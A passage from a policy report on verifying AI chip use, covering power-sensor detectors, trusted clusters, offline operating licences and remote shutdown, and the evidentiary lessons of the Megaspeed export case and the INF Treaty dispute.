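Earlier experiments trained software to recognise forbidden work from labelled examples. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp achieved 97 per cent accuracy on kinds of model absent from the training examples. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent when the operator diluted a lightweight form of training, though a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari used the chip's own readings and reached 98 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip, but detected only 43 per cent of work disguised in a similar way.

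Kimpson's detector was trained only on permitted work, meaning answering queries and sitting idle, and treated anything else as suspicious, so it needed no examples of cheating. On the test day, the H200 answered queries and sometimes switched to training for five seconds to four minutes. The detector raised an alarm for all 188 training episodes that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

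Those are strong results for a small test. The model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody tried to adapt the hidden training to fool the detector. The false-alarm rate would also be a problem in a large facility. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though this rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. A verifier looking for a run near 10²⁶ FLOP could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips raised alarms together.

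The more serious weakness is that the recording of permitted work can be contaminated. Kimpson slipped 18 five-second samples of training into the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, and detection fell to zero for one disguised run, in which training and query-answering shared the chip. The detector raised fewer alarms on permitted work than before and still recognised undisguised training, so inspectors who tested it with an ordinary training job would have thought it was working.

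Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips were running during the recording. They would also need to know whether a recording from one chip was valid for others, which an experiment on one H200 can't establish. The probe is easy to fit to chips already in use.

### A cluster that both sides guard

Re-running samples of declared work requires computers that neither government can secretly alter, in a place where neither can copy information it isn't entitled to see. Baker and colleagues call for small trusted clusters that both sides can physically secure. The verifier would learn only the results of the re-runs and of any safety tests.

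If the verifier repeated 3 per cent of the work at the data centre outside Beijing, about 300 H100s could keep up with the 10,000 under inspection. At $30,000 each, they would cost $9 million. Guarding them might cost more. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and the host would have to bring its most valuable models into a building that its rival's engineers had helped to secure.

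The chips need not be trustworthy if the parties control everything that goes in and out. The gateway proposal suggests putting taps around the trusted cluster to do this. It suggests using the same model of chip in the cluster as in the host, which also makes the results easier to reproduce.

The table shows which of the four claims in a treaty each device would help to test.

| Device | Claims it would help to test | Use with existing chips | What is still missing |
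|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | The declared work took place, it obeyed the rules, and the same chips did nothing else | Possible through a new network controller or plug-in card, with less complete data | Automatic checks of declared operations, and a case that holds against a state |
| Network taps | The declared work took place, and the declared facility did nothing else | Easy at the edge of the data centre, harder between chips | Working devices, and software to match traffic to declared work |
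| Power sensors | The declared facility did nothing else | Easy, with a clamp on the supply cable | Tests on many chips and large models, and a safe way to record permitted work |
| Trusted clusters | The declared work took place and obeyed the rules | Needs no change to the chips under inspection | A site that both sides have secured, and better tests for forged code and data |

None of the four would find a cluster that the state had never declared.

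### How two rivals could accept one device

Publishing the design helps, but reviewers can still miss a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. They suggest that both sides examine an existing design and demand a reason for every choice, or design a new device together. They think joint design may be most necessary for the enclosure, because the science of physical defences is less mature than cryptography and has fewer ways to prove that a design works.

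Rivals who couldn't work together could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification and put both in every device. A certificate would count only if the two outputs matched, so neither side could forge one alone. The device would lock if the outputs differed, so either side could also stop the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers. Petrie and Aarne consider three processors that decide by majority, but the parties would then have to agree on who made the third.

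Each side could also build the enclosures for the other's chips. An American team, for example, would have a strong incentive to make a case that Chinese engineers couldn't open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the guarantee processors, since the side that built them might hide a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips.

A sound design doesn't help if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie propose locking the production machines to the approved design, keeping observers from each bloc on site, and sending finished processors to randomly chosen testing facilities. Inspectors would take apart about one device in a thousand, and customers would receive devices at random so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch. If n devices are compromised, the chance that inspectors select at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 compromised devices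 and about 99 per cent for 5,000. Inspecting a fleet of 100,000 H100s this way would use up 100 chips, worth about $3 million.

The gateway proposal relies less on the factory, citing a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. The gateway therefore limits what its processors can transmit. The verifier's processor calculates the hashes and sends them out through one optical fibre. A passive splitter on the fibre, which divides the light without electronics, gives the host an identical copy, so the host can check that only hashes are leaving.

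The verifier's processor might still hide information in the timing of the hashes, so the host's own equipment re-times them before they leave. A second splitter then lets the verifier check that this equipment changed only their timing.

The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite the free parts of each packet, and either side could hide a message in numbers it chose. Each side's device therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random. A FlexHEG device could send its output the same way, since it only has to send a short certificate.

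### Cost and timetable

Petrie and Aarne's roadmap budgets $10 million to $100 million for a working version that fits leading chips. The labour estimates for its four parts (the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the record of operations and the automatic checks) add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. An early prototype existed by April 2025, but it only took detailed power measurements.

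The cost of each device is less certain. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate an extra 1 to 2 per cent added to their hardware costs in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulators required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support. For the 10,000 chips outside Beijing, those percentages would come to $3 million to $6 million, $15 million and $60 million. These are targets for the engineers, and nobody has yet priced a finished device. A second set of processors from the other bloc would raise the cost further.

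Chip companies would also worry about speed, and about reliability, because a fault in an interlock could interrupt a training run across thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne's fallback is to use a less critical component, such as the module that manages each server. A fault there would do less damage, but the processor would no longer be on the main route for data, so the owner could falsify its readings more easily.

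The timetable is the strongest reason for doubt. The 2025 design goals included large-scale deployment by 2027. Petrie and Aarne estimated that devices added to existing chips could be in use two to four years after a major project began, if integration went smoothly. If manufacturers had to build the processor into new chips, the old ones would remain useful for leading AI work for 3.7 to 7.9 years after that effort started. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in 2024. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. The gateway simulation and Kimpson's single H200 are still far from a deployment of any size.

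*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* responds to the objections that its proposal is excessive and that it will arrive too late. A few prototypes would be enough to run trustworthy safety tests on finished models, even if nobody could yet monitor whole training runs. Less secure versions could help governments regulate companies at home. If rival states came to trust each other more, inspections and whistleblowers might make the devices unnecessary, but the research would still have improved the security of AI chips.

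A device that a state might defeat could also be good enough for a treaty. The same report summarises a simple model in which states keep an agreement if three conditions hold: a cheating state would have no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning the resulting race, the race would carry at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and victory would be worth less than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. If defeat and catastrophe are both valued at 0 and the existing balance at 1, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, almost the same as keeping the agreement. But the conclusion depends on how each government values victory, which no device can measure.

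### What an export version would leave out

Aarne and Petrie note that a mechanism for enforcing one country's export controls does not need to be internationally trustworthy. BIS has to trust it, but a foreign buyer only has to accept it as a condition of sale. They add that openness would still help trade, because customers would be more willing to buy chips whose security devices they could examine.

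Export controls and demand for better protection of models could therefore fund the first devices. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes an early version that combines Confidential Computing with a custom network controller for each server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. Governments might then require this version in some data centres abroad. Years of use would show how often the seals failed by accident and how much the devices interfered with repairs, which treaty designers would also need to know.

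A version built only to satisfy something like the Chip Security Act would need far less. Huizenga's amendment addresses whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination such as China, so a signed reply, a timing check and a tamper-evident case would be enough. The manufacturer could leave out access to the chip's memory, the record of operations and the FLOP count. It would have no reason to put the devices on chips inside the United States, and the enclosure would only have to resist tampering by a reseller rather than by a national laboratory.

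Software could later supply some of what was missing, but only if the first devices had enough spare computing power and a connection that let them read the chip's work. Otherwise, a treaty would have to wait for replacements. Petrie and Aarne cite Epoch AI research suggesting that a generation of chips stays useful for leading AI work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Adding the connection from the start would probably cost much less than replacing the devices, but an exporter gains nothing from it under current law.

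Opening the design later might be harder than adding features. Beijing would be examining a device that Washington had first used to police Chinese buyers, and Chinese regulators already suspect location checks of being surveillance. American officials could share the design documents and let Chinese engineers take samples apart, as the FlexHEG proposal recommends for the move to a treaty. They would also have to let Beijing veto changes to the device's rules, and an export agency is unlikely to offer a veto while it still uses the device against smugglers.

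## Operating licences and remote shutdown for chips

Location checks and FLOP counts give officials evidence that they still have to act on. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, wants chips that stop working unless the government has approved their use. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and that the chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

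Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips himself, had announced a similar aim eighteen months earlier. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) describes his plan for rules to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Reuters judged blocking startup technically harder than tracking, and the Chip Security Act requires only something like tracking. Foster says Nvidia's representatives have told him, though never in writing, that the company could implement the Act's measures. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and the conversation was about tracking, so his account is weak evidence about licences.

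The reports of Foster's new plan leave open who would issue the licences, how long they would last, and what a chip would do when its licence expired. The meaning of "connect" also matters, because if a chip checked its licence only when it joined an outside network, a buyer in Shenzhen could run thousands of chips on a private one.

### What the Chip Security Act leaves out

As the Argentine news site Infobae points out, the Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Under a clause in Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause would also cover a licence that a chip needs to keep running.

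Both sides of the debate have overstated what the bill does. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The relevant clause only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to require them, and a neighbouring clause preserves the Secretary's other powers under export law. The Secretary might therefore still be able to make a shutdown function a condition of some licences, and a manufacturer could add one voluntarily.

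The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the Senate bill would in effect make manufacturers install a kill switch, which could endanger lives if the chips were running medical or safety equipment. But the provision it cites only required officials to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. That danger would be real if the study led to a requirement.

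It is not yet certain that the clause will become law. Eastland reports minimal changes to the Act, so the clause probably survived, but she does not mention it, and the final text had not been published when she wrote.

### How an offline licence works

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a version of the licence called offline licensing. A regulator signs a permission for a fixed amount of work, a counter on the chip records how much the chip has done, and the chip stops or slows down when the permission runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, citing the RAND analysis, that the H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory traffic and power use. Engineers would have to add the logic that compares a counter with the licence.

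Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned the idea into a design that manufacturers might deliver as a firmware update. It works like this:

1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its protected memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this particular chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
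3. If the licence passes, the chip records the number and adds the permitted amount to its meter. If not, the chip refuses to compute and asks for a licence.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The method is called "offline" because the chip needs no network connection. An owner could collect the identity numbers of chips on an isolated network, email them to the regulator, and load the licences that came back. A remote kill switch differs mainly in that an official's command has to reach the chip, which the owner can prevent by unplugging a cable. Unplugging a licensed chip does not keep it running indefinitely, because it still needs a new licence when the current one runs out.

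The licence expires through use, so it needs no clock. Adding an end date would require a clock that the chip's owner couldn't turn back.

Petrie lists several ways to cheat. An owner could install older firmware that lacks the licence check, so the chip needs a counter that only moves forward, which lets it reject earlier versions. An owner could also stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could require a signed report that the chip had used its last licence before sending another. Physical tampering with the meter is harder to stop, and Petrie proposes using several meters and comparing them.

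The chip's record of used licences has to be just as hard to alter. Petrie suggests storing it in spare fuses, of which a chip may have only tens or hundreds. If each 29-day licence used up one fuse, a hundred fuses would last nearly eight years.

Petrie estimated that engineers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. That may have been optimistic. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cited an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

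### The licence as a meter

Suppose a licence permits 10²¹ FLOP. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the licence lasts

10²¹ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

If a regulator issues one such licence to each of the 10,000 chips outside Beijing, those chips can do at most 10²⁵ FLOP in total before they need more licences. The regulator knows this limit without visiting the building, provided nobody has defeated the counters. It couldn't get the limit from a location check, however precise.

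With a FLOP meter, a verifier doing compute accounting would no longer have to guess how efficiently the chips ran. If the operator declared a run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days and secretly did another 7.8 × 10²⁴, the chips would use a quarter more allowance than the declared run required.

Petrie's own design counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because the aim was to switch chips on or off for export control. The example licence permits 10¹⁵ cycles, which an H100 running at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in a week. Cycles measure time better than work, since in that week a chip might do 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation or up to 5.9 × 10²⁰ at full speed. Using this licence for a treaty would therefore bring back the utilisation problem, so a treaty would need a licence that counted FLOP.

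Even a FLOP licence gives only an upper limit on the work a chip has done. In Petrie's design, a chip loses the unused part of its licence whenever it is switched off, so the licences issued can add up to more work than the chips did. The licences also don't show whether the work was training. An issuer that granted each of the 10,000 chips only nine licences would know that those chips could not exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP by themselves. But a fleet of 100,000 chips would use up 10²⁶ FLOP of allowance every 29 days even if it only ran a chatbot. For large fleets, the meter would supply the total, and the verifier would still need to re-run samples of the work to learn what it was.

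### Stopping a smuggled chip

Operating licences appeal to an export agency because they can reduce the value of a smuggled chip even if BIS never finds it. If the $30,000 price of an H100 buys four years of use, then 29 days of use is worth about $600, so a smuggler who couldn't promise the buyer further licences would have little to sell.

A smuggler with a front company could still promise buyers licences, because a licence names a chip but doesn't tie it to a place. If Company-1 in the Super Micro indictment had needed licences for its servers, it could have applied for them as the apparent owner and emailed the files to China.

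But the application would have undermined its story, since an owner whose servers are supposedly still in boxes has no reason to ask for permission to run them. BIS could then have checked the chips' location before renewing the licence by requiring a timed reply to a nearby landmark server. If the chips did not reply, the licence would lapse and they would stop working. Without a location check, licensing mainly creates more paperwork for smugglers to falsify.

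Nvidia's new requirement that some overseas cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence could supply part of the evidence for renewing a licence. Petrie thinks regulators, not manufacturers, should make the decisions, because a manufacturer might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. Nvidia could still distribute the signed files from its existing servers.

Operating licences would burden honest customers. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur would depend on an American office to keep operating, and might buy from Huawei to avoid that. Supporters reply that such control could allow more trade. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that if officials could locate chips and deactivate them in forbidden countries, they would have less reason to extend export controls to the countries that smugglers pass through.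 Huizenga's amendment applies similar reasoning to location checks. It calls for the Secretary to recommend ways of loosening controls on some countries for chips that have security mechanisms.

The argument for shutting down stolen or smuggled chips is strong, because their owners have no right to them and the government disabling them has no treaty with the owners to protect. The remaining objection is that a function able to disable smuggled chips can also disable lawful ones, whether by mistake or because an attacker controls it.

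### The dispute over the H20

China raised that objection in 2025, when neither a licence scheme nor the Chip Security Act was in force. Nvidia had designed the H20, a slower chip, for the Chinese market to stay within American limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April and relented in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20 and submit documents. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

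Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post that made the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." company policy. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He rejected the comparison with the feature for erasing a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature.

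The Chinese agency published no evidence that the H20 contained a shutdown function. Its claim about tracking had more support, since Foster had told Reuters in May that much of the technology for locating chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. This does not show that anyone was tracking the chips. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so trade policy may have contributed to the questioning.

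Even if Nvidia's denial was true, Beijing could still reasonably worry, because the denial described the chips only as they were then. Petrie's design would be delivered as a firmware update, signed with the same key that Nvidia uses for ordinary repairs, so a chip with no shutdown function today might acquire one later. The owner would have to install the update, but Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. Beijing would therefore also need to know what Nvidia might sign in future, which no inspection of the H20 could reveal.

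Since then, Nvidia has changed its practice on tracking more than on shutdown. Fleet Intelligence has no announced power to disable a chip.

### A switch in a rival's hands

The H20 dispute concerned a commercial product that Chinese companies were free to refuse. Under a treaty with operating licences, a government would knowingly accept the shutdown function in data centres that might serve its hospitals, banks and armed forces.

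The first danger is coercion. If Washington signed the licences for the 10,000 chips outside Beijing and stopped renewing them during a dispute over Taiwan, the licences would expire at different times over the next 29 days, after about two weeks on average, and China would have that long to give way. China would want to stockpile licences beforehand, but the issuer has to prevent stockpiling if the licences are to enforce a cap.

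An attacker outside both governments could also exploit the system. Forging a licence requires the issuer's signing key, which the issuer can guard closely, but stopping chips from running only requires keeping genuine licences from arriving, perhaps by disabling the office that issues them. Licences are small files, so the office could send them by courier in an emergency, but only if it had planned for that and still had access to its key.

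Ordinary faults in single chips would matter far less than a fault at the issuer, which can stop every chip at once. Ten thousand chips would need about 126,000 renewals a year. If one in 10,000 failed, about 13 chips would stop, compared with the roughly 1,750 hardware failures a year that the Meta figures imply. Petrie's defence against tampering adds another source of false alarms. A chip whose meters disagreed might discard its remaining allowance, and a worn sensor could cause the same disagreement as an attack.

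Designers could soften the penalty for a missing licence by slowing the chip to a tenth of its normal speed instead of halting it. A run of 289 days would then take nearly eight years, while essential services could continue on a small share of the machines. Designers could also cut the chip's fast connections to other chips, which would still let it answer queries. O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypted connections that limit how many chips can work together. These changes would not remove the threat, but a rival would gain less from using it.

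### The case for enforcement in the chip

Licences avoid a weakness of inspections, the delay between discovering a violation and acting on it. If inspectors detected a forbidden 29-day run on 100,000 H100s in its second week, the two governments would probably still be arguing about the evidence when the run finished.

A licence that lapses can work without states having to agree on a punishment during a crisis. It also reduces what a state gains by cheating, while inspections raise the chance that the state is caught. If a state would gain nine times as much from a secret run as it would lose by being exposed, deterring it takes a 90 per cent chance of detection. If a lapse stopped the run so early that the gain only equalled the loss, a 50 per cent chance would be enough.

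O'Gara and colleagues argue that the ability to enforce rules would make countries more confident that others were complying, and so more willing to cooperate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "pause button" that would let a central authority halt intensive AI development after the chips were in use, for instance if a model turned out to have dangerous capabilities. Inspections would not allow this in an emergency, because inspectors can only ask operators to stop.

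The benefit depends on the size of the licence. If each of 100,000 chips holds one unused licence for 10²¹ FLOP, the fleet already has permission for 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the entire cap. To keep the unused allowance below a tenth of the cap, each licence would have to be smaller than 10²⁰ FLOP, which lasts a chip just under three days. For a million chips, the limit would be 10¹⁹ FLOP per licence, or about seven hours of use.

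Licences short enough to stop a breakout by a large fleet would therefore mean that the host was always hours or days from a general shutdown. They would also use up a hundred spare fuses in less than ten months. Today's chips would therefore probably need the alternative that Petrie describes, in which the chip sends a fresh request for each authorisation and keeps no permanent record.

On-chip enforcement also covers only the chips that have it. A state that makes its own processors could build some without the licence check and keep them off the register, and refusing to renew the other chips' licences would not slow down the unregistered ones.

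### Sharing the signature, or giving up the veto

Petrie suggests requiring each licence to be signed by several regulators, or by a fraction of an approved group, such as two-thirds. The immediate purpose is to protect against a stolen key, but it could also stop one government from controlling remote shutdown alone. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* lists holding an unexpired licence among the rules that the parties to a FlexHEG scheme might choose together.

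If a licence needs signatures from k of n signatories, any n − k + 1 of them can block it. With nine signatories and a two-thirds rule, a licence needs six signatures, so four refusals are enough to shut down a data centre. Requiring more signatures makes improper licences harder to obtain but hostile shutdowns easier. The trade-off is worse with only two rivals, because either can stop the other's chips if both must sign, and each can license itself if one signature is enough.

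Baker and colleagues suggest a different solution. The host would issue licences for its own chips, and its rival, as verifier, would receive a copy of each one. The rival could then monitor how much use was licensed but could not shut the chips down by refusing a licence.

One way to stop the host from issuing secret licences would be to number them and have each chip accept them only in strict order. If there were copies of 12 licences for a chip and an inspector found that the chip had used its fourteenth, the host would have to explain the two missing copies. The inspector would still need to trust the chip's record, so the counter and the key would have to resist tampering by the host's engineers. The host might object that a sudden rise in licences would reveal when it had started an important project. Reporting monthly totals for the whole site would partly hide such a rise.

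| Who approves a licence | Who can stop the chips | Main weakness under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| The rival government | The rival government | Coercion, and an attack on its licensing office |
| Both governments | Either government | Each side can shut down the other |
| Six of nine signatories | Any four signatories | The parties must agree on who the other seven are |
| The host, with copies to its rival | Only the host | A violation continues until the host stops it |

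For export enforcement, BIS could use a licence that it alone signs, once engineers had built and tested the firmware. A chip's refusal to run without a licence would not carry over to a treaty between rivals, because neither Beijing nor Washington would be comfortable with its data centres depending on the other's signature, however well the chips were hardened. The usage counter could carry over after hardening, as part of compute accounting, and visible licences would let the parties start using it before settling who could shut down whose chips.

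A panel with the power to refuse licences might become acceptable later, perhaps for a small number of very large clusters used only to train new models. A forbidden training run would be quickest on those clusters, and stopping them would not interrupt essential services such as hospitals. The parties would first have to make sure that no such services depended on them.

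## Megaspeed and the 9M729 missile as two standards of evidence

A missing licence, a late reply or an odd meter reading rarely proves a violation by itself, and the suspected party will usually have an explanation, so somebody has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. For BIS, American law sets the level of proof, which rises with the severity of the penalty. Two governments that have signed a treaty have no court above them, and each needs to convince other countries as well as itself. The disputes over Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile, show how different these situations are.

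### What officials have said about Megaspeed

In November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice Departments issued a rare joint statement about an open investigation. According to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), Commerce opened the case in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges and did not say which items they were investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

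Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia and imported about $2 billion of its hardware, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that the decision followed a visit during which Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff look in some boxes. In October 2025 Nvidia said publicly that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products, but did not mention that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

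The following month Bloomberg showed Nvidia Malaysian and Indonesian trade records. The records suggested that Megaspeed's subsidiaries had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia had told the US government it saw in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia then visited separate warehouses and confirmed that they held boards of the type with the largest discrepancy. An Nvidia official would not say how many boards were there or when they would be used, although Megaspeed had imported them more than six months earlier.

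Indonesian police also searched the premises of a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found seemingly unused racks and no AI chips, according to one unnamed official cited in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The official also said investigators believed much of the hardware had gone on to China.

Unused racks and chips in boxes are consistent with smuggling, but also with a company buying hardware faster than it could build data centres. On 3 December 2026 Huang told senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

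If delivered chips had faced a deadline to come online, investigators could have focused on the ones that missed it and asked Megaspeed to produce them, though the missed deadline alone would not have shown who had the chips.

### What BIS needs for each step

Sellers have to act on suspicion before BIS does. An exporter that knows of a plan to divert chips is liable, and Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS requires exporters to inquire when a transaction shows warning signs, known as red flags. A buyer who will not say what the chips are for is a typical red flag. An exporter cannot escape this duty by avoiding the information. American export rules also count awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge, so a seller who strongly suspects diversion and ships anyway is also liable.

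BIS can impose a new licence requirement by telling a company that a sale carries an unacceptable risk, according to the law firm K&L Gates's article on the November rule. It can also put a company on the Entity List, which names firms that need a licence for American goods. The standard for listing is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, makes the decision.

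The committee added Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November 2026. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. It could make that judgment without establishing that any chip had gone to China. The consequences are still severe, because officials now presume that they will refuse Megaspeed's licence applications, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

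Poor cooperation can be enough to put a company on the Entity List. BIS cited evasive or misleading behaviour during checks among its reasons for some 2024 additions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions expanded to more Chinese, Russian, other entities*. BIS also keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose good faith it could not confirm. Since 2022 it has been able to move a company from that list to the Entity List if the company's government keeps preventing a check.

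Fines and prison sentences require stronger evidence. BIS can impose a civil penalty itself, but if the company contests it, BIS has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred. A criminal conviction requires the Justice Department to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant wilfully broke the rules. If the defendant is abroad, prosecutors also need another country to hand them over.

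| Step | What American officials need | Megaspeed in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for records or a visit | A suspicion | Done in May and June 2025 |
| Refuse a licence | A judgment that the risk is too high | Now the presumption |
| Add to the Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts | Listed on 23 November 2026 |
| Impose a fine | A violation more likely than not | None announced |
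| Convict | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of a wilful violation | Criminal investigation open, no charges |

Officials can be slow to act even when the standard of proof is low. More than two years may have passed between the start of the Megaspeed investigation and the company's listing, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts demanded an explanation for the delay.

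Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*, a reposted news report, says Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about servers. They did warn her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role, which is often easier to prove than the offence under investigation. Inquiries into the company and six other people continue.

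An example with invented numbers shows which of these steps a missed reply could justify. Suppose BIS sees 51 long silences in a year, 50 caused by faults and one by a diversion. Each silence then has about a 2 per cent chance of being caused by a diversion, which justifies a letter. If honest owners repair 48 of the 50 faults within two weeks, three silences remain and the chance rises to one in three. That probably justifies a visit, and perhaps a listing if the owner obstructs it. BIS could not fine anyone on those odds without further evidence from the visit, such as an empty rack and a forged shipping document.

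### The accusation against Russia

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. They could inspect each other's sites until 2001, when the treaty's inspection period ended. The ban had no end date, so after that each side had to rely on its own intelligence to check compliance.

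In July 2014 the US State Department formally accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. American officials had raised the matter privately the year before. The public accusation did not name the missile or say when and where it had flown, because the government feared such details would reveal how it had found out. Russia said the accusation was too vague to answer. A White House official first publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 in late 2017.

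A year later Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, described how he believed Russia had done it. The treaty allowed a country to test sea-launched or air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. According to Coats, Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Only someone who knew that both tests used the same missile could see this, and the evidence for that was secret.

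The United States said it had privately given Russia much more, including the coordinates of tests and the names of the companies that built the missile. Russia replied that it had received no proof. It first claimed not to know which missile Washington meant. After Washington named the 9M729, Russia acknowledged the missile but said its range was lawful.

In January 2019 Russian officers showed a launcher and the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists near Moscow, and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 km. The United States and several of its allies stayed away, arguing that nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at it on display. The argument is sound, since a cruise missile's range depends on its fuel and engine. However, the United States had never shown the public anything comparable to what Russia had offered to show.

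Russia in turn accused the United States of having missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire forbidden cruise missiles. Washington denied this. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. American officials said that the two launchers were configured differently, but Russia took the test as confirmation of its complaint.

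### What persuaded NATO

NATO moved towards the American position in stages. In December 2017 its members said that a Russian missile system raised serious concerns. In July 2018 they said that a violation was the most plausible explanation, given that Russia had provided no credible answer. On 4 December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers concluded that the 9M729 broke the treaty, and the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

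American officials briefed allies on classified intelligence that the public had not seen, and the Dutch government told its parliament in November 2018 that it could confirm the finding from its own sources. Russia's shifting answers also helped persuade allies. But this took more than four years, even though these governments already shared secrets and depended on American protection. Countries such as India and Brazil had to decide whom to believe without any way to check the claim.

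Baker and colleagues list the same weakness in their proposal for AI, noting that national intelligence is harder for third parties to verify than other kinds of evidence. A government can use it to decide whether a rival is cheating, but it is much less useful for convincing a country that trusts neither government.

Better physical evidence emerged after the treaty had ended. In October 2025, eleven years after the original accusation, Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had fired 9M729s at his country, and a Ukrainian military source said that one had flown more than 1,200 km. People outside government could examine photographs of the debris.

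The United States kept its radar tracks secret, but even if it had published them, Russia could have called them forgeries, because American equipment had recorded them and American officials had stored them.

### A signature, a time and a silence

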